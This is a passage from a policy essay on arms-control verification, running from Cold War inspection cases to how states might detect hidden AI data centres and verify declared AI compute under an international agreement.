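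If W is 7, the condition becomes 3.96 + 0.9X ≤ 10, so X can be at most about 6.71. If a conflict without inspections would leave A with 6.5 and B with 3, with the other 0.5 destroyed, then inspections can improve A's prospects by only about 0.2.

Suppose inspectors would raise the chance of detection in the closed state from 0.3 to 0.7. If their visits also raise X to 6.6, at B's expense, the deal still works. A conflict would now leave B with less, so V falls from 3 to 2.9 and B has more to gain from arming. This raises the detection needed slightly, to about 0.55. If the same visits raise X to 6.9, the deal fails, even though the inspectors would catch cheating often enough. The two states could agree to fewer visits or fewer sites, but that would also lower the chance of detection. Sometimes no level of access is both revealing enough for A and safe enough for B.

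The same inspection usually harms a closed state more than an open one. In an open state, newspapers and company reports have already published much of what an inspector would notice, and private firms may own the sites. In a closed state, the army may own them, and a visit can expose corruption, poor equipment or disloyal officers, which helps the government's enemies at home and abroad. Inspections of a closed state also have to be more intrusive, because outsiders can see so little without them.

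Whether a state accepts inspections also depends on which activity is banned. Checking a ban on producing nuclear material requires inspecting a few large plants, but checking a ban on turning that material into bombs could require inspecting many military bases, because the work is small in scale and resembles ordinary explosives testing. Coe and Vaynman think this explains why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases. Easy access to the bases would have closed what critics called a loophole, but it would also have given the United States a list of targets.

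### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. Economic sanctions would stay until inspectors confirmed that it had. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) did much of the inspecting. Saddam Hussein secretly had the weapons destroyed in 1991, and Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once the sanctions ended. Iraq kept obstructing inspectors and stopped cooperating with them in 1998. In 2003 the United States invaded, largely to end weapons programmes that no longer existed.

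Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors to protect Saddam rather than to hide weapons. The office in charge of hiding the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and his palaces were big enough to conceal forbidden work, so inspectors had good reason to visit both. But a visit would show how to get past his guards, and the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. The CIA had placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such security sites, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss the danger. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

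The case also shows the weakness of one possible remedy, a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying. UNSCOM was supposed to be neutral, but American intelligence infiltrated it.

*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter that draws on the same captured recordings, puts more weight on Saddam's belief that compliance would never end the sanctions. In August 1991 he complained to his advisers that he had given everything up and received "not even a piece of bread." Iraq then told inspectors mostly what it thought they already knew. When Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had overseen weapons work, defected in August 1995, Iraq expected him to reveal everything, so officials put boxes of weapons documents in a henhouse on his farm and hinted that inspectors should look there.

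A later CIA review concluded that major concealment had ended that year. But the documents also proved how much Iraq had hidden, which made the inspectors more suspicious. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq complied on weapons. Saddam told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

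If he was right, the reward S was never really on offer, and Iraq would have gained little even from harmless inspections. The recordings support this explanation well for the early and middle 1990s, though according to the chapter, threats to Saddam's rule mattered more later, especially after 1998. Coe and Vaynman's claim that there would have been no war without the transparency-security trade-off therefore looks too strong.

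Iraq had also destroyed many of the records that could have proved the weapons were gone. Coe and Vaynman reply that enough access would still have settled the question, because the American-led Iraq Survey Group established the facts at modest cost. But that group worked after the invasion, when Iraq no longer had a government with secrets to protect.

### Warships and missiles

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open dockyards, where spies and reporters could see them. The British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or checking the size of their guns. The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 held back spending on big ships until the mid-1930s without inspectors.

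Aircraft were much harder to check, since a factory could switch from building airliners to building bombers. Allied supervisors had monitored German forces after the First World War with some success, so the great powers knew that intrusive inspection could work. France wanted such inspection for any agreement on land or air forces, but Britain refused. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some British stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. Ministers especially worried about France finding out, because it relied on a British promise of help against Germany.

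Inspections do less harm to open states on average, but particular sites in an open country can still hold damaging secrets. Britain, an open state with a free press, refused inspection partly to hide its weakness from a friendly country. US officials worried that inspections would show Japan how weak American defences in the Philippines were. In 1991 the United States opposed routine biological inspections mainly to protect its own defensive programme.

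During the Cold War, better satellites made some inspections unnecessary. In the failed 1964 talks on a missile freeze, the American government did not really want the inspections it was demanding, because Soviet visitors might learn about American warheads. By the time the two countries signed SALT I in 1972, satellites could reliably count missile silos and submarines. They could not count the missiles themselves, so SALT I limited launchers. The missile balance had also changed by then. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer missiles than the United States.

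Coe and Vaynman also compare two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles, whose mobile launchers could move at night to avoid detection by satellites. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Soviet officials refused. American officials slowly realised that they could not accept such inspections either, and called the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal because Soviet inspectors could have demanded to see a breakfast cereal factory. That round broke down when American missiles began arriving in Europe, so inspections were not the only obstacle.

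In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, American technicians found a narrower method. One Soviet factory made both the SS-20 missile, which the INF Treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had identical first stages but second stages of different sizes. From the factory gate, inspectors could measure the second stage with an X-ray device without opening the missile's container. The Soviet Union accepted continuous monitoring at this plant, the United States accepted it at one of its own, and the two signed the treaty in December 1987.

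Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the risk of inspections. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were, "all that shame". He lost the vote to Mikhail Gorbachev's political colleagues, who had concluded that inspections would embarrass the army more than they would endanger the country.

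The change of mind makes the theory harder to test. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, accept that the trade-off depends on what leaders think they need to keep secret and that such views can change, so a historian could call the trade-off severe whenever talks failed and mild whenever they succeeded. Coe and Vaynman partly avoid this problem by citing what officials said before the outcome was known, as in the Politburo meeting. But they picked a few important cases rather than testing the theory on a full list of negotiations.

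### Three inspections or seven?

The model treats each state as a single decision-maker. In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, Gallagher (1990) argues that this misses a large part of the problem. She says states agree on verification when the important people at home and abroad want the treaty and expect the burden of the checks to be tolerable. Opponents of the treaty can block it by exploiting real difficulties with the checks, so domestic politics helps decide how much verification counts as adequate.

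The dispute over a complete nuclear test ban is a good test of her argument. It ended in 1963 with the two sides at three and seven inspections a year. Time's *Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 the United States suggested 20 inspections a year and the Soviet Union three. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew even that offer, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies".

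The United States originally wanted to inspect one in five of the underground events that instruments could not identify. *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean, 1963) describes how Dean, the American negotiator, explained this calculation to a Soviet minister. Soviet scientists had said there were at most 60 such events a year, which would mean 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were more, and Washington would have asked for up to 20 inspections. Dean said in late 1962 that the number could come down to between eight and ten because detection research was improving.

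Soviet officials came away believing that Dean had offered far fewer inspections. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy in December 1962 to accept an "offer" of two to four. Dean denied making it. He had told the minister that two or three inspections would amount to one, because the United States would never dare to use up its last. By February 1963 the United States had lowered its demand to seven. Khrushchev withdrew his own offer on 15 July, at the start of the final talks in Moscow, as the State Department's *Editorial Note* records. Three weeks later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the narrower treaty.

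At one inspection for every five events, seven inspections would cover only 35 events, well below the Soviet scientists' own figure. Better instruments may explain some of the drop from 20 inspections to seven, but American officials had disagreed about the right number for years. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, written during the deadlock, suggested that progress in seismology had made American insistence on inspections look unwarranted.

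American proposals could also serve purposes other than reaching an agreement. In 1962 Kennedy considered supporting a British plan with fewer inspections, partly because he expected the Soviet Union to reject it and take the blame. Coe and Vaynman write in their own appendix that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have thought unsafe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse.

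Opponents of a test ban could correctly point out that a state can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Daley notes that the practical danger depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces a test would leave. Opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as reason to reject a ban. *The politics of verification* (1993), a study of later talks on limiting underground tests, likewise found that opponents of a ban misrepresented the uncertainty in American monitoring and so delayed progress. Gallagher's history ends with the Reagan administration announcing that a complete test ban was not a priority even if it could be satisfactorily verified.

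Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves disagreed about how likely the Soviet Union was to cheat and how much it would gain. If inspections had revealed no other secrets, both governments could have accepted as many as the most sceptical hawk demanded. The domestic argument therefore mattered because inspections would also have exposed other secrets. Khrushchev's statement that more than three inspections a year would amount to spying supports this. A 1963 paper prepared for the American arms control agency also concluded that Moscow's main worry was military, since visits could help the United States choose targets.

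The reply works for hawks who would support a treaty if they were sure of catching violations, but not for people who wanted to keep testing, because they would have opposed even a perfectly verified ban. The Reagan announcement shows that such people could control policy. Both problems were probably present in 1963. Soviet fear of spying helps explain why Moscow resisted many inspections, but it is hard to see why three visits a year would be safe and seven intolerable.

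### Better detection and better spying

New START, the last binding agreement that let the United States and Russia check each other's long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 (Rakotoarimanga, *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, 2026). Some analysts hope that new technology will make future agreements easier to check, but Vaynman argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that this depends on the tool. She expects small satellites to help, because they watch from outside without needing anyone's permission, but she expects AI monitoring tools to make agreements less likely.

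Her main reason is what she calls demonstrable control, the ability to limit what a tool collects and to prove that limit to the other side. A fixed camera has a known view and resolution, whereas a human inspector can turn his head, and nobody can check what he remembers. The inspected state can't easily tell what an AI system will infer from the data it receives. The inspecting state could explain how the software works, but that would reveal its own secrets.

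Daley extends this argument to agreements about AI itself. He imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare every training run above a certain amount of compute. The inspecting state could use the same software that detects undeclared runs to infer from routine records how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's chips are. It can also store the records and analyze them again years later with better software.

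Fear of spying makes the inspected state hand over less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Daley would slow this feedback loop with checks that reveal only whether a state is complying, and would let the inspected state audit the data collected. He admits that nobody knows whether such checks would work against a hostile government.

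Daley does not estimate the size of these effects, and better analysis can also help an agreement. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis raises both A's chance of catching B from outside and X, the advantage A gains from inspections. For the closed state in the example with W at 7, outside detection was 0.3 and a deal needed about 0.53. If better software raised outside detection to 0.55, A would no longer need inspectors. If it raised detection only to 0.45, A would still need them, and the same software might let inspectors learn enough to push X from 6.6 to 6.8, above the limit of 6.71. A deal that would have worked with the older tools would then fail.

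## Could a secret AI project be found, and a declared one checked?

A state could break a limit on AI training either in a secret data centre or in one it has declared. Inspectors can do little about a secret site until somebody finds it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that they focus more on declared sites than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think finding hidden chips will be the first task to become impossible as dangerous AI needs less hardware.

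### Following the chips

Very few companies can make the parts of an advanced AI chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. Inspectors at these factories could count each new chip and track it to a monitored site, and if the count failed, governments could stop production.

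Koopmanschap and Barten don't expect anyone to build a secret factory for leading chips in the next few years, because it would be too large and complex. But they don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Huawei designs chips in China and SMIC manufactures them there, and outsiders could count those chips reliably only with China's consent.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, estimates the world's AI computing power at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Its records link 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips (apparently also counted in H100-equivalents) to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million are in China, and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the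 remainder, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the chips, though it looked just for the largest sites.

Smuggling makes the count less reliable. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's AI compute. Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways, from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and from evidence of chips on sale inside China.

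Individual shipments are much harder to document. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. That would buy about 430 H100s at roughly $31,000 each, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's middle estimate. A government could start a secret AI project with smuggled chips, though they may not end up in one.

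### Looking for the building

Satellites can search a closed state without its permission. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts (MW) of electricity and turns almost all of it into heat, which cooling towers or large chillers remove. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, just 3 per cent of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside one that small would be unusual. But 3 per cent is still many buildings, so an analyst would need other evidence before accusing anybody.

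The table shows how quickly the visible signs disappear as a site gets smaller. The times assume the chips run at 40 per cent of full speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite might show | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large industrial site | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment too big for the building | 3 days | 290 days |
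| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 290 days | 79 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Their main evidence is a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four sites is a very small sample, and they accept that intelligence agencies may do better than a single public study.

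Electricity records can also help reveal a secret data centre, because data centres use almost the same amount of power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories have equally steady demand. There may be only 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW in the world, although this estimate probably leaves out many Chinese ones. Above 0.1 MW there are 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much power. Investigators would need the electricity company's records, which a closed state would not let them have unless an agreement required it.

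Outsiders can learn a lot about a large site in China. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) includes an estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But the hardest part of such an investigation is finding the site and identifying its owner.

A government that wanted to hide a site could disguise it or suppress some of the usual signs. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the upper end would be hard to conceal. They are very uncertain how much concealment could achieve.

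### People who might talk

Nuclear programmes often came to light through informants and purchases rather than photographs, and an AI project would employ people who might talk. The Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat produced roughly one important defector per 450,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a secret AI project with 1,000 staff would have about a 1 per cent chance of producing such a defector in five years. The true chance is probably higher, because many AI researchers publish or have worked abroad, and their colleagues may notice if they go quiet. Some proposals therefore include tracking where researchers work, and most include protections for whistleblowers.

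AI may change how well spies can do this work. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical intelligence cheap but overwhelm analysts with disinformation and noise, so human sources will matter more. It also warns that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign officers will operate. That would help closed states most, because they already watch their own people closely. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies get better at collecting and analyzing information on foreign AI development.

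### Sixteen chips

A treaty could set its limits far below what satellites can detect. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a draft that does so. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, could cause human extinction. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition with these limits:

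- no training run above 10^24 operations;
- official approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24;
- no group of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take around 18 days to carry out 10^22 operations and about five years to carry out 10^24, so the limit on chips is consistent with the limits on training. But satellites can reliably detect a site only if it has at least 10,000 chips, 625 times as many. A hidden site with 10,000 chips could break the ban on large runs in three days.

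The coalition that Scher and colleagues propose would use satellites, supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, spies, electricity data, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. Even so, it would probably miss many small clusters. The 16-chip rule would still help, because any larger cluster outside a monitored site would itself be a violation, so inspectors would not have to work out whether the chips were doing commercial or forbidden work.

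A higher limit on training would be easier to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals for a limit, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need almost eight years to reach 10^27. But a limit that high might permit the systems its supporters worry about.

Recent models show that this drawback is serious. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the American AI company Anthropic, writes that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that were among the most capable in the world. A ban on training runs above 10^27 operations would have stopped none of these models. Kaplan adds that public estimates of their training compute were usually too high, so outsiders misjudged even a company that is based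 in an open country and sells its models to the public.

### Less hardware every year

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computing. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the amount needed falls about sixfold a year. The table shows how many H100-equivalents a dangerous project that needs 100,000 today would need later, at that rate and at half that rate.

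| Years from now | Sixfold gain a year | Threefold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 16,700 | 33,300 |
| 2 | 2,800 | 11,100 |
| 3 | 460 | 3,700 |
| 4 | 80 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 13 | 410 |

If the computing power the project needs shrank sixfold a year, it would fall below the satellite limit of 10,000 chips after about 15 months and reach the draft treaty's 16-chip limit in just under five years. The 16-chip rule therefore looks less extreme, since it gives governments several more years before a forbidden project fits within the limit. Chips are also becoming more efficient, so the same number of H100-equivalents will need less space and electricity.

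The calculation assumes that the hidden project obtains every improvement, whether by invention, theft or reading published papers. It also covers only the final training run, although researchers use a great deal of compute on experiments beforehand. Kaplan thinks better algorithms have contributed most to recent progress, but he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Finally, the calculation shows what it takes to reach a fixed level of capability, which is the right measure for a danger such as help with making a biological weapon. It is less useful for judging military advantage, because the rival's permitted systems may have improved in the meantime.

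Scher and colleagues propose slowing these gains by banning some research on algorithms as well as large training runs. They would check the research ban through interviews, whistleblowers and other methods. But research on algorithms can be small and leave few physical traces, so the research ban would be much harder to check than a limit on chips. In a closed state, it would have most of the problems of the Biological Weapons Convention.

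Spreading the work over ordinary computers would not currently let a hidden project train a leading model without data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful training run across scattered locations has reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of leading models, and it used specialised AI chips. Training one leading model on phones and personal computers would take an estimated 5 to 10 per cent of all those in the world, which nobody could organise in secret, though that estimate will shrink as training methods improve.

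### A scenario with a hidden Chinese project

The most detailed account so far of how a covert project might fare under an agreement is *AI 2040*, a long scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group. It follows a policy called Plan A, which the group presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Under Plan A, the United States and China take joint control of new chips, trace the old ones and move both into licensed data centres open to each other's auditors.

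Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, says that investigators could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that China would need more than a decade to turn the 1.5 per cent it hid into a decisive advantage. The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates that a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the agreement could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That range covers the middle 80 per cent of its estimates, so 1.5 per cent is close to the pessimistic end.

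A share this small can still be a lot of hardware. Today, 1.5 per cent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents is 300,000, which could carry out 10^26 operations in ten days. The scenario assumes that the world's stock will reach about 200 million by the start of 2029, and in one version China hides about 500,000.

Plan A argues that the hidden project would advance slowly because everyone else would have far more compute. About half of the 200 million chips would be doing AI research, so the hidden project would have about 1/200 as much research compute. If it also received the full sixfold gain in efficiency each year, it could reach the open projects' starting position in about three years. For this to take ten years, its efficiency could grow by a factor of only about 1.7 a year. The forecast that it would take more than a decade therefore depends heavily on keeping new algorithms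 away from the hidden project.

Plan A deals with the risk from hidden projects by increasing the capability of permitted AI mainly through more chips, while holding back new algorithms, because a hidden team can copy an idea much more easily than a data centre. But both countries would accumulate huge numbers of chips, which they could switch to an AI race if the agreement collapsed. In the scenario, detection also improves, partly through reliable lie detectors, which do not yet exist.

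Astral Codex Ten accepts that such an agreement would stop working once university-scale hardware could train a dangerous AI, because anybody could then hide a few scattered machines. Plan A is therefore a way to use the years while large projects are still visible, and nobody can say with much confidence how long that will be.

### Checking a site that inspectors can enter

Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. Three reports from 2025 set out most of the possible methods for checking this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists up to a hundred measures. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* groups its proposals into six layers, including functions built into chips, devices attached to them and ways of getting information from staff. Each layer should be able to detect cheating even if the others fail. *Verification for International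 AI Governance*, from the University of Oxford, describes a "digital perimeter" that would record all data entering or leaving a group of computers.

The simplest check is to switch the machines off and make sure they stay off. Inspectors would learn almost nothing secret, and Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the last resort for keeping declared sites under control. But governments would give up the commercial value of the chips, so most researchers look for ways to allow some work and detect work that isn't allowed. A full check could go through four stages.

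| Check | What it can establish | What the inspecting state learns |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The declared chips are in place | Their number, type and location |
| Network taps | The operator cannot later alter its record of the data that entered or left | Short codes and their timing, but no readable content |
| Recomputing samples | The recorded results came from the declared program and inputs | Whether the results match |
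| Evaluation in a trusted facility | The work was of a permitted kind | An answer in a form that both sides agreed beforehand |

To check a declared project, inspectors would compare the chips on the racks with the operator's declaration and the manufacturer's sales records. They could then use seals, cameras and regular visits to check that nobody moved the chips. This resembles a nuclear audit, but counting chips reveals less than measuring plutonium, because the same rack can be used to answer customers' questions and, later that day, to train a forbidden model.

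**Network taps.** Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that sits on every data connection between a data centre and the outside world. It computes a hash of the traffic, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The operator keeps the original data, and inspectors receive only the hashes, which don't reveal the contents. Later the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator must produce the data that match them.

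The operator may fear that the device sends out more than hashes, so an optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspectors. The inspectors may fear that the operator will hide messages in the timing or the unused parts of the traffic. The device therefore evens out the timing and overwrites many of the unused parts with random numbers that both sides help to generate.

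Inspectors can keep the work manageable by checking a random sample of the records. If the operator has misreported a fraction *p* of the records and the inspectors check *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 0.1 per cent and *k* at 3,200, the chance is 96 per cent, however many records there are. With *p* at 0.001 per cent and the same number of checks, it falls to about 3 per cent. An agreement would therefore have to limit how much computing a single record can cover, so that a few false records could not conceal a large training run.

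The taps cannot directly stop an operator from training a forbidden model inside the building. They make it hard to send the finished model out, but only if guards also stop people from carrying it out or adding a secret connection. Cankaya and colleagues leave this physical security to others. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

Limiting the speed of connections between racks of chips in a data centre could make forbidden training harder. Large training runs usually require racks to exchange huge updates, whereas chips that answer users' questions send mostly text. If an update for a very large model were one terabyte, a connection limited to 10 megabytes a second would need about 28 hours to send it, while one that carries 4 terabytes a second would need a quarter of a second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*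 considers such limits. However, newer training methods exchange less data and could partly get round them.

Inspectors could also force the operator to clear its chips' memory from time to time, so that a secret training run would keep losing its progress. samdorey's *Memory Wipes*, on the blog of the British engineering company Amodo Design, describes how to prove that the memory was cleared. The inspectors send enough random numbers to fill the memory and then ask for them back. An operator that had kept other data would not have room to store all the numbers. The process is meant to take minutes, but an early test took about a day for a single rack and may have left more than 100 terabytes uncleared.

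**Recomputing samples.** A hash proves that a record has not changed since the device made it, but the operator could still lie about what produced the data. Inspectors can check by running the declared program again on the recorded inputs and comparing the results. For instance, they might run the declared model on a user's recorded question and see whether it gives the recorded answer. They would rerun only a small sample, so the checks could require little extra computing.

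AI chips do not always give exactly the same answer twice, because they do many sums at once and adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the rounding error. Inspectors have to accept small differences or honest operators will fail the test, but an operator may be able to hide information in those differences. At a workshop in May 2026, Roy Rinberg of Harvard University presented a prototype that deals with this problem, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. Most of the progress so far is in checking models that are already answering users, and the summary lists checks on training as a direction for future research.

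An agreement could require that certain chips be used only to answer users. Inspectors would then only have to confirm that all recorded work was of this kind. It is harder to allow some training while limiting its scale or purpose.

Confirming that an operator ran the program it declared doesn't show that the agreement permits that program. Deciding whether it does may require examining the model, the code and users' messages. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes doing this in a trusted facility, on computers with no connection to the outside world. The operator would bring in the selected records, and only an answer in an agreed format would come out.

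It would be very hard to make a chip that both the United States and China trusted completely. A hidden flaw might enter during design, manufacture or packaging, and neither side could repair it later. The system overview avoids this problem by separating the powerful computers that rerun the work from simple devices that compare results and control what leaves the room. The inspecting state must be able to trust the result, and the operator that nothing else gets out.

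If somebody managed to smuggle 1,000 bits a second out of such a room, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. But a page of notes on a new training method, at about 24,000 bits, would take 24 seconds. These facilities may therefore protect finished models much better than the ideas behind them. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, the most serious loss from inspections may be the few pages that explain how a rival gets more out of its chips.

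### Other ways to produce the evidence

Zero-knowledge proofs are another way to check a computation. The operator proves mathematically that it ran a particular calculation without revealing the secret parts, such as the model. Such proofs could replace much of the trusted facility. They have usually taken vastly more computing than the work they check, but the AViD summary reports rapid progress over the past two years. Inspectors could also reduce the computing needed by asking for proofs of only a small random sample of calculations. Countries would still have to agree on which calculations to permit.

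Chip makers already sell a simpler form of evidence called confidential computing, which encrypts the work on a chip and produces a signed statement of what software the chip is running. In January 2026, Nvidia announced a system that does this across a whole rack of 72 AI processors, the first of its kind according to VentureBeat. It may suit companies that want to protect their models from theft, but it is weaker as evidence for a treaty because every country must trust the manufacturer and its keys. China would have to trust an American company, and the United States any equivalent from Huawei. Current systems also offer limited protection against an operator who can tamper with the hardware.

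Sensors that measure electricity use from outside the chip avoid some of these problems. They can roughly show what type of work a machine is doing without reading any data. The AViD summary suggests that this lack of detail could be an advantage between rival states. But it also makes cheating easier to hide, so inspectors would probably combine the sensors with other checks.

### The first trials

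Leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the request and the company's trial. Amodo is building a system that combines network taps with recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips.

A larger test is under way in Europe. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a trial on two servers with 16 H100 chips at a government-funded research institute. Lucid, a start-up, will try to show where the chips are, what work they are doing and which model they have loaded. The institute will devise its own attacks on the system without showing Lucid the plan, and the two have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails. One target is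 to estimate computing work from electricity use to within 10 per cent.

Independent attacks matter because a method that works with an honest operator may fail against a government that is trying to cheat. Lucid cites a review by Amodo that found good progress on the underlying algorithms but much less on turning them into working systems. Work was behind schedule on securing the recomputation servers, physically protecting sites, and ensuring that the taps were installed correctly. Nobody had begun hostile testing of recomputation.

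Lucid says its trial is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". A large data centre may have 100,000 chips, more than 6,000 times as many as in the trial, and nobody has solved how to fit and check that much equipment. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that suitable technology could be ready in one to two years, but the published trial results do not yet provide much support for it.

The European project is due to last 18 months. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a dangerous project that needed 100,000 H100-equivalents at the start would need about 6,800 by the end, too few for satellites to detect reliably. Lucid's equipment works only on declared chips, so even if the project succeeded completely, it would not show whether a state had a second, undeclared site of that size.

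## Can threats stop research that rivals can barely see?

A government that cannot find a rival's hidden project can still threaten to punish the rival if the project is discovered. For the threat to work, the rival must know which research would trigger the penalty. The government must discover that research before it succeeds and be able to stop it or penalize the rival for it. The rival must also believe that complying will spare it the penalty.

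### How large must the penalty be?

Suppose a government gains 10 from a secret project if it succeeds unseen, and loses 20 if another state discovers it. If *q* is the chance of discovery, the government's average gain is 10(1 − *q*) − 20*q*, or 10 − 30*q*. The threat deters the government only if this is below zero, so *q* must be above one-third.

When *q* is 0.25, the project still has an average value of 2.5. The penalty would have to exceed 30 to deter it, because a quarter of the penalty must outweigh three-quarters of the prize. The table gives this threshold for other chances of discovery.

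| Chance of discovery | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 90 |
| 0.02 | 490 |

If secrecy cuts the chance of discovery from 0.8 to 0.1, the penalty has to be 36 times as large to deter a government. An eightfold increase would keep the expected penalty the same, but secrecy also makes the government more likely to win the prize.

Very large threats are hard to believe, because war or severe sanctions would also hurt the state making the threat. If the rival thinks there is only an even chance that anyone will carry out the threat of 20, the chance of discovery has to be above two-thirds, instead of one-third, to deter it.

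The promise to spare a state that complies matters just as much. If a compliant government still had a 10 per cent chance of being punished, a penalty of 20 would deter cheating only if *q* were above 0.4. If guilty and innocent governments were equally likely to be punished, no penalty would deter anyone. Libya gave up its secret nuclear programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korean officials said this showed the danger of disarming.

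### A plan to deter superintelligence

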